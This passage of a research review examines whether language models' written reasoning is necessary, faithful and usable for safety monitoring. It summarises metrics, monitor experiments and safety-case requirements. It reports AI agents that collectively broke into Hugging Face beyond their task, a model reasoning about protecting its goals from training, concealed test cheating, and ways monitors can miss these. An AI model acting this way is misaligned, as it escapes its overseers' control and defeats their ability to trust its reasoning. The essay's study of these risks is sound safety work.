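The high scores are doubtful too. When o4-mini received a review and one sentence of reasoning, it returned its original judgement only 1.6% of the time. There were two possible labels, so random guessing would have matched about half the time. A likely explanation is that many responses contained no readable answer and the scoring counted them as changed judgements. If this also happened when the researchers deleted sentences, it would have inflated o4-mini's necessity score.

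Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of answers with and without any reasoning is more informative. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 20 points in 13 of the 22 combinations of model and task they classified. Some of these gains may be artefacts. Kimi-K2.5, for instance, supposedly got only 3% of film reviews right without reasoning, again far below what guessing would achieve. But DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 55 points on school maths, even though deleting a single sentence changed only 3.6% of its answers. Its accuracy on those problems depended on the text, but seldom on any particular sentence. On film reviews, it did one point worse with reasoning than without, which is better evidence that the text there was unnecessary.

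### Cutting the text short at every point

A measure that removes more than one sentence at a time is less vulnerable to redundancy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the reasoning after each token in turn and recorded how probable the model's original answer was at that point. Let $p_k$ be this probability after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$. Their Causal Importance of Reasoning is

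$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Here $M$ is the average of the two distributions, each of which has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the two distributions are identical. A CIR near zero means the original answer was about as probable near the start as at the end.

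CIR depends on both how much the text helps and when the answer becomes probable. Suppose one decisive sentence raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The divergence between those two values is 0.37, using natural logarithms. If the sentence comes halfway through the text, CIR is about 0.18. If it comes a tenth of the way through and the rest is padding, CIR is only 0.04, even though the answer depends on the sentence just as much.

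Yu and colleagues applied the measure to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles, algorithms and maths. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On a task that required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. On a geometry task, the text became more detailed and CIR rose. So reinforcement learning doesn't reliably make a model depend either more or less on its reasoning.

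Another measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is whether a second model can get the same answer from the text alone as from the text and the question together, once any statement of the answer has been removed. SR fell on 17 tasks. SR measures how useful the text is to an outside reader, so a model could write a clear solution without using it to reach its own answer.

The researchers also trained new models to answer the same tasks directly, without written reasoning, and the results support their interpretation of the low scores. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5 points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning was therefore unnecessary only on the low-scoring tasks, where the models needed it neither to learn the task nor to answer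 once trained.

On some of those tasks, the model may have bypassed its reasoning because it couldn't yet reason well about them. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model on worked explanations that left out the final answer. With 64 explanations, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4, versus about 0.05 with none, and final accuracy was also much higher.

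Adding CIR itself to the reward also raised CIR without reducing accuracy. But a model can earn that reward by making its answer unpredictable until the end, so a higher CIR after this training is weaker evidence of better reasoning. CIR also measures only whether the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. The loan model would probably score low because it could give the answer without its analysis, even though the content of that analysis usually determined the recommendation.

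### Models with known faults

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct result of these tests in advance. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore built models with known faults, which they call pathologies, and checked whether simple measures could detect them. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on three tasks, which involved rearranging binary strings, reasoning about dates and finding connected regions in a grid.

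| Fault | How they built the model | Test that should detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc reasoning: the answer comes first | Put the correct answer in the prompt | Remove the reasoning |
| Encoded reasoning: the words have hidden meanings | Rewrite the reasoning with a codebook | Paraphrase the reasoning |
| Internalised reasoning: the work happens outside the words | Train on reasoning about a different task | Substitute irrelevant reasoning |

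All three tests compare the probability of the model's answer before and after the change. For removal, the score is

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{removed}}}{-\big(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{removed}}\big)},$$

where 0 means that removal had no effect and values near 1 mean that it greatly reduced the answer's probability.

Each test detected its intended fault, and the difference from the original model generally grew during fine-tuning. The paraphrasing signal, however, was sometimes clearest early in fine-tuning and then faded.

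The post-hoc model was an easy case, however. Its prompt contained the correct answer, even during the removal test, so the test detected a model that could copy the answer. That is easier than detecting one that had worked it out before writing. The prompts for the other two models were similarly explicit: one contained the whole codebook, and the other an instruction to write about an unrelated task. Liu and colleagues have shown that their measures work on these deliberately built faults, but subtler ones that arise in ordinary training may look different.

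The formula also gives small and large effects similar scores. If removing the text lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is 0.88. If it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is still 0.83, although the answer remains very likely. Reporting only the score could greatly overstate how much the answer depends on the text in the second case.

### Steps that matter and steps that look important

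Even when a model needs its reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step without deleting anything. They stopped the model before the step, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from a point just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

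$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$. They called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points.

A sentence's wording may reveal little about how much the answer depends on it. In a solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake in setting up the problem, and this had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. It later wrote that the mistake might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

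In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extended reasoning turned off, about 1.8% of steps were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps from the text. The best model without special training reached about one-ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On correct solutions, the trained models reached only 10–20% of the possible score, so most of what made a step important was not apparent to them from the text.

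The 98% of the text outside the 1.8% figure can still be useful. A step has no advantage if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. For example, a capable model evaluating a long logical expression may need to write down the value of each part, but because it does so every time, each of those steps has an advantage of zero. The threshold also leaves out gradual progress. Twenty steps that each raise the chance by 3 points could take it from 30% to 90% without any of them counting.

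"Early" also means something different here than in forced-answer tests. With the extended reasoning mode on, the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. The 50 continuations include all the reasoning that follows, so this result shows that the model could solve these problems reliably. It doesn't show that the model could answer them without writing anything, although Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

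### Working notes that are not explanations

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a way to understand text that a model uses but that doesn't explain its answer. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word at a time to a whiteboard. The board has to hold whatever the person needs in order to continue. It can leave out most of the thinking, and its words may mean something different to the person than to a visitor. In the same way, a model generates each token from the tokens before it, $S_k$, and adds the result:

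$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "followed by". The text is the state of a continuing calculation.

One example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To calculate 42, the program needs the five numbers before it, but a reader can't tell from those numbers how the program combined them. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its notes would be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would mislead a reader but be just as useful to the program.

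This explains how text can be needed and used without being a true account. Levy and colleagues state as a general fact that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but the evidence doesn't support that for every case. In the Python example, the written correction and the change in the hidden states came at about the same point. The Catalan notes are incomplete, but each number in them is a real intermediate result, whereas the loan model's reasons were invented.

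Counterfactual replacement can sometimes reveal what such notes leave out. Suppose a researcher changes 14 to 15 just before the program computes the next number. If the program follows the sequence's definition, multiplying pairs of earlier numbers and adding the products, it will now write $15 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 15 = 44$. If it uses a shortcut that multiplies the last number by 3 at this point in the sequence, it will write 45. If it has memorised the sequence, it will still write 42. Without the change, all three programs produce the same notes. If a language model wrote that it had added up the products, an answer of 44 after the change would be evidence that its explanation was true.

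## What wrong beliefs about a component do to safety claims

Many arguments that an AI system is safe depend on what one of its components does. They usually take this form:

1. The component performs function F.
2. People can inspect, restrict or remove the component.
3. Therefore, people can inspect, restrict or remove F.

A supervisor who reads a model's written reasoning can see the plans the model makes there, but may miss others, because the model may also be able to plan without writing anything. A safety argument that relies on monitoring a component therefore also needs the premise that, on the inputs that matter for safety, the model performs the monitored function only through that component.

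Suppose an official wants to stop the three invented models from naming the capital of France. Deleting the memory table would not stop the model that keeps the table as a backup. Reading the table to predict answers seems to work for all three, since every table holds "Paris" and every model answers "Paris". The official would see the difference only on a question where the table and the ordinary layers disagreed.

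The choice of inputs matters too. A model might need its written reasoning to solve school maths problems but not to decide whether to mislead a user, so a test on maths alone is weak evidence about deception.

Researchers often take the first premise for granted. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Seventeen of the 27 papers on autonomous systems did so.

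### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, make the case for using a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of bad intentions. This might work, they argue, because a model needs to reason in writing on some tasks and tends to do so on others even when it could manage without.

The transformer's design means a model has to write down some of its work on tasks with many dependent steps. While a model processes its input, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A plan of 200 steps, each depending on the one before, would not fit into 60 layers that did one step each, so the model would have to write something along the way.

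Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use their chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The first conclusion depends on the architecture, because looped models and models with continuous thoughts can do long calculations without writing them out. Korbak and colleagues warn that such designs could lose the safety advantage of readable reasoning.

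The second half depends on models using words in their ordinary sense. They learn to do this from human writing, but nothing in outcome-based training requires them to continue. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that three reasoning models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. Claude models were more legible. The text became harder to read as the questions became harder, so the tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning may also be the ones where that reasoning is hardest for a monitor to understand.

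A model could legibly write out every step of a calculation without mentioning what the result is for. It is also uncertain whether the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning.

When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, monitoring depends on its tendency to write it out anyway. This has worked in practice, since models that exploited flaws in their tests have often written things like "Let's hack". But Korbak and colleagues state that when the writing is optional, a clean record "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety". For example, a monitor that read thousands of the loan model's analyses would have found no mention of nationality as a reason.

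### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Critics of monitoring often cite experiments in which something in the prompt changes a model's answer but is never mentioned in its reasoning. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes one early experiment of this kind as a test of a simple causal chain, from question to reasoning to answer. The results did not fit that chain, because the answers changed and the cause did not appear in the reasoning.

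However, a monitor may not need a complete account. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines whether a model's chain of thought contains enough information to detect a particular kind of thinking. METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue, because the answers were whole numbers that it was unlikely to guess.

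Earlier versions of this experiment used clues that a model could understand immediately, such as a note that the answer is A. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to work it out without writing anything, which shows whether the model needed written reasoning to do so.

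METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This standard was lenient because a model could pass by working through the clue while giving a false account of where the numbers came from. Under a stricter standard that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably honest, even when the clues were difficult.

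METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the first model had used a clue. It saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It did almost as well on clues that the models could use without writing out their reasoning.

This is good evidence that reasoning can be incomplete and still informative. Zaman and Srivastava make a similar point in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* about texts that fail the older test because they omit a hint. In some models, more than half of those texts were faithful by other measures.

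METR's detection rate may not carry over to ordinary use, though. An unusual prompt made the models use the clues reliably, and it may also have made them write about the clues more. The clues came with problems the models never solved unaided, while the honest solutions came from problems they sometimes solved, so the difference in difficulty may have helped the detector.

False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 involved a clue, this detector would raise about 39 alarms per 1,000 runs, and only one would be correct. That may be acceptable if each alarm just makes the model try again, but investigating every one would take a person a lot of time.

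### Motives inferred from transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills, ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked.

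Much of the evidence for this aim came from the agents' reasoning. METR used AI systems to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each agent with every motive it expressed. The AI systems tagged 97 agents as interested in the scoring program, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail.

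The agents' actions support the conclusion. Before the attack, some had set up programs to report how the scorer ran, which makes sense if they were trying to learn about it. Many were also confident that their own tasks were impossible, so searching for solutions would have been of little use to them.

But neither the tags nor these actions show that an agent joined for the reason it wrote. Over 90% of the agents that had already been on the board for several hours joined quickly, and many had no clear explanation of how the attack would help. The agents could have joined because they tended to do whatever the group was doing, and given an interest in the scorer as their reason.

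Counterfactual replacement could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would restart an agent just before it joined, change its reasoning to say that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer, and count how often it still joined. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had withdrawn that model.

The same transcripts show that a written objection may have little effect on what a model does. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, but METR found that such doubts very rarely limited the agents' behaviour. The objections are therefore good evidence that these models could recognise the problem, but not that recognising it would stop them.

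A monitor is also a component, so beliefs about it need testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the transcripts, was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' conduct look better than it was. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of an agent's actions. The ones METR found were small and obvious, but they mean that an investigator can't assume a transcript is accurate.

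In a second report, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its present actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

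Højmark and Newman, of the safety lab Apollo Research, worry that the same reasoning could help a model protect bad goals by behaving well during training to keep training from changing them. Their best guess is that the habit came from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

How much these transcripts prove depends on the conclusion someone draws from them.

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
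|---|---|
| The model can reason about its own training | Such text appears without anyone asking for it |
| This reasoning led to a particular action | Changing the reasoning changes how often the model takes the action |
| The model has no such aim, because no such text appears | The model can't pursue the aim without writing about it |

The GLM-5.3 transcripts are direct evidence for the first conclusion. The second needs an intervention like the one described for the Hugging Face agents. Safety claims usually require the third, and transcripts can't establish it without a separate test of what the model can do when it isn't allowed to write.

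The text can also be too convoluted to interpret. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning about their tests became so elaborate after much reinforcement learning that researchers had trouble telling whether a model believed it was in training.

### Whether thinking first makes a model safer

Another common claim is that a model makes better decisions about which requests to refuse if it reasons before it answers. The component here is the reasoning text, in which the model is meant to weigh a request against its safety rules. A monitor only has to read this text, but the claim that reasoning improves safety holds only if the text improves the model's decision.

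Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. A model can improve the first figure by refusing more requests of every kind, and the second by refusing fewer, so only an improvement in both would show better judgement.

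For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most answers in each set were refusals. The majority decision was the same with and without thinking for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of request. No model improved on both measures. Thinking made three of the models more likely to comply with both kinds of request, and made the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse both.

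A change in caution alone would produce this pattern, even if the model understood the requests no better. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses everything above 5. Two harmful requests score 6 and 8, and two harmless ones score 3 and 7. The model refuses both harmful requests and one harmless one. If thinking raises the limit to 7.5, the model accepts both harmless requests and one harmful one. The scores have not changed, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

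Ri and colleagues also looked at when the decision was made. A probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token could rank eventual refusals above eventual compliance with a score of 0.84–0.95, where 0.5 is chance. They then cut the reasoning off at several points and sampled eight answers from each. If $q$ is the share of refusals among those answers, they measured how undecided the model still was by

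$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when every answer is the same. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model. A model that refused 95% of the time would score 0.19.

Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't necessarily a fault, because many requests are clear enough to need no thought. The more troubling finding is that much of the apparent deliberation had no detectable effect. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before and after each switch and found no statistically significant change in the refusal rate for 71–92% of switches. This test could have missed small changes, but about three-quarters of the switches came when the model was already giving the same decision at least 95% of the time.

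Text in the reasoning can still change how these models respond. SafePath, a method that adds a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning, lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but also raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder clearly affected the model's decisions, so the weakness is in the models' own reasoning, which seldom helped them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

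Training usually involved a similar trade-off. One method, ThinkSafe, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, STAR-1, had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, reducing refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. A developer could make either result look like a clear success by reporting only the rate that improved.

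The study doesn't rule out the original claim. Larger models may use their reasoning better, and refusing a request is only one kind of safety decision. Ri and colleagues also turned thinking off in models that had been trained with it, which is a fixed-checkpoint ablation. Training with reasoning might have improved the quick decisions they now make without it, much as HRM's outer loop helped mostly during training. A retrained ablation would test this. For models like these four, though, having a thinking stage is not evidence that a model makes safer decisions.

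### Dangerous skills in removable parts

Some safety plans depend on keeping a dangerous skill in a part of the model that developers can delete. Developers have little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a part. Even when researchers trained adapters only on attention matrices, much of the adapters' effect passed through MLPs.

Gradient routing tries to create the separation during training. Researchers choose which parameters may learn from which examples. If $g_i(x)$ is the gradient for parameter $\theta_i$ on example $x$, the update becomes

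$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, g_i(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the parameter may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. Selective gradient masking applies this to dangerous knowledge. When a text carries the label "dangerous", the mask is 0 everywhere except in a reserved group of parameters. The developers delete that group after training.

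This gives better grounds for the first premise than searching a finished model for the skill, because the developers know which parameters the labelled texts could change. But the rest of the model may still acquire the skill, either from dangerous texts that the labelling missed or by combining related facts from harmless texts.

Once the reserved parameters can predict dangerous text well, an unlabelled text of the same kind leaves less error for the ordinary parameters to correct, which may help the developers. A bypass can leave a component idle in the same way, but here the developers want the ordinary parameters to stay idle.

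DeepSeek's memory tables show why developers have to measure what remains after a deletion. The tables clearly hold facts, but one model kept about 30% of its score on questions about obscure subjects after its tables were removed. If those facts had been dangerous, a developer who claimed to have deleted them would have been wrong about a substantial share. A matched model that DeepSeek trained without a table also learned most of the same facts, so a model whose table has been deleted could probably relearn them in its other parts.

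A claim of removal therefore needs more than a low score on a test of the dangerous skill. Deletion might have damaged the model in general, and the skill could return when someone repairs the damage. Scores on unrelated tasks would help rule this out. A better check is to compare the edited model with one of the same size that never saw the dangerous texts. If the edited model relearns the skill much faster than the other model learns it, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

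### Concepts in readable parts

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make its decisions readable by passing them through named concepts. A network $g$ first turns the input into a score for each concept, and a second network $f$ sees only those scores:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

To identify a bird, for example, the model might score "red wings" and "short beak" and then name the species from the scores. A person can read the scores and correct one to see how the answer changes. Because $f$ does not receive the picture, information about the picture can reach the answer only through the concepts, just as restricting attention in Titan-Llama forced information from earlier segments to pass through the memory.

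The design forces information to pass through the scores, but the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings and short beaks. During training, the first network might learn to score "red wings" as 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. A person reads both scores as "yes", while the second network uses the difference to tell the species apart. If someone rounds both scores to 1, accuracy on these two species falls from 100% to the 50% expected from guessing.

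Leakage undermines a claim that the model bases its decision only on approved concepts. In a medical model, the score for "fluid in the lungs" might also carry information about which hospital took the scan. The model could then base its diagnosis partly on the hospital, even though the hospital is not an approved concept.

To detect extra information in the scores, a researcher can take two inputs with the same true value for a concept and swap their scores for it. If the scores carry only the concept, the answers should stay the same. Rounding the scores is another test, but the second network may not have been trained on exact zeros and ones. Training a new second network on rounded scores would show how much accuracy is possible without the extra information.

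### Parts that only look idle

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of discarding a component that still matters. Suppose a model has two parts that each recognise requests for help with weapons. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer removes one to save computing time. Later fine-tuning weakens the other, and the model begins to help with such requests. The deletion test was accurate, but it only measured the effect of losing one part while the other still worked.

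Tests can also miss a component that matters only on rare inputs. If it matters for one request in 10,000, a test on 2,000 random requests has an 82% chance of including no such request. Song and colleagues found the weakness of their matched control only by testing it on fetal scans, which it had never been trained on. Safety components are often intended for unusual cases, so average performance is a particularly poor reason to discard them.

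It would be unwise to assume that a model's reasoning text is useless because a person can't understand it. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, researchers cut off the reasoning where it became too hard to read, and accuracy fell by 53%, although some of the loss may have come from removing readable text that came after the cut.

Finally, a component may be unnecessary for the answer but still useful to a monitor. The usual measures of how much a model uses its reasoning can't detect this, because they only track changes in the answer. An engineer who deleted every passage of reasoning that had no effect on the answer might remove the ones in which the model stated its purpose.

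### What a safety case should state

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers can't yet make a robust safety case that relies on reading a model's written reasoning. They would need ways to keep the reasoning readable, or to translate it if it becomes unreadable. They would also need to measure which dangerous things a model can do without any written reasoning.

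The second requirement follows from the missing premise. To rely on a monitor, a developer has to show that the model can't cause the harm by a route the monitor doesn't observe. The table below lists what the evidence should include, with invented entries for the claim that a monitor would detect a model sabotaging a company's software.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The test, and the result that would have counted against the claim | Stop the model from writing any reasoning and measure whether it can still carry out the sabotage; frequent success would count against the claim |
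| The inputs | Long programming tasks like those the model will do in use, including rare opportunities for sabotage |
| The controls | The same tasks with irrelevant text of equal length in place of the reasoning; the monitor's false alarms on honest work |
| The size of the effect | Success falls from 60% with reasoning to 0 in 2,000 attempts without it |
| When to test again | After any further training, or any change to the architecture or the monitor |

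Even the result of zero successes in 2,000 attempts needs a stated upper limit. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or one in 670, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate might be acceptable for a model that gets a few such opportunities a year, but not for one that gets thousands a day.

The controls matter because a model may fail without its reasoning even if it doesn't need it, for example because it isn't used to answering immediately. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length would help show whether the model needs the reasoning itself or only the extra token positions. A developer who relies on a pattern in the model's internal states needs a different control, because the patterns that suggested search in Coconut also appeared in models that never fed a thought back as input.

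Components need retesting because training can change how useful they are for safety even when their task stays the same. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model to give shorter reasoning. Another model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer and on whether a person could follow it. The combined score was the geometric mean of the two ratings. On difficult science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

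They then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that predicts the model's output. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ reasoning texts, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after reasoning text $k$. The reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar p_i}, \qquad \bar p_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n},$$

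where $L_i$ is the length of the output in tokens. This turns counterfactual replacement into a training signal, because it compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is after the other texts. Suppose there are two texts and a one-token output. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If the probability is 0.8 after both, the reward is zero.

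A model could also earn this reward by giving its words private meanings. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given reasoning text. With this penalty, the training recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept about 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the lost rating.

A harder case was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks with reasoning that concealed the cheating. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model just to write more raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so the extra length explains little of the gain. The improvement is more convincing because the monitor was not used in the new training, but it still missed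 nearly two-thirds of the cheating.

A monitoring result applies to the version of the model that was monitored. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers measure monitorability during training and consider returning to an earlier version if it declines. Højmark and Newman also want outside evaluators to study models throughout training, because a model that learns to protect its goals from training may already have done so before anyone tests the final version.
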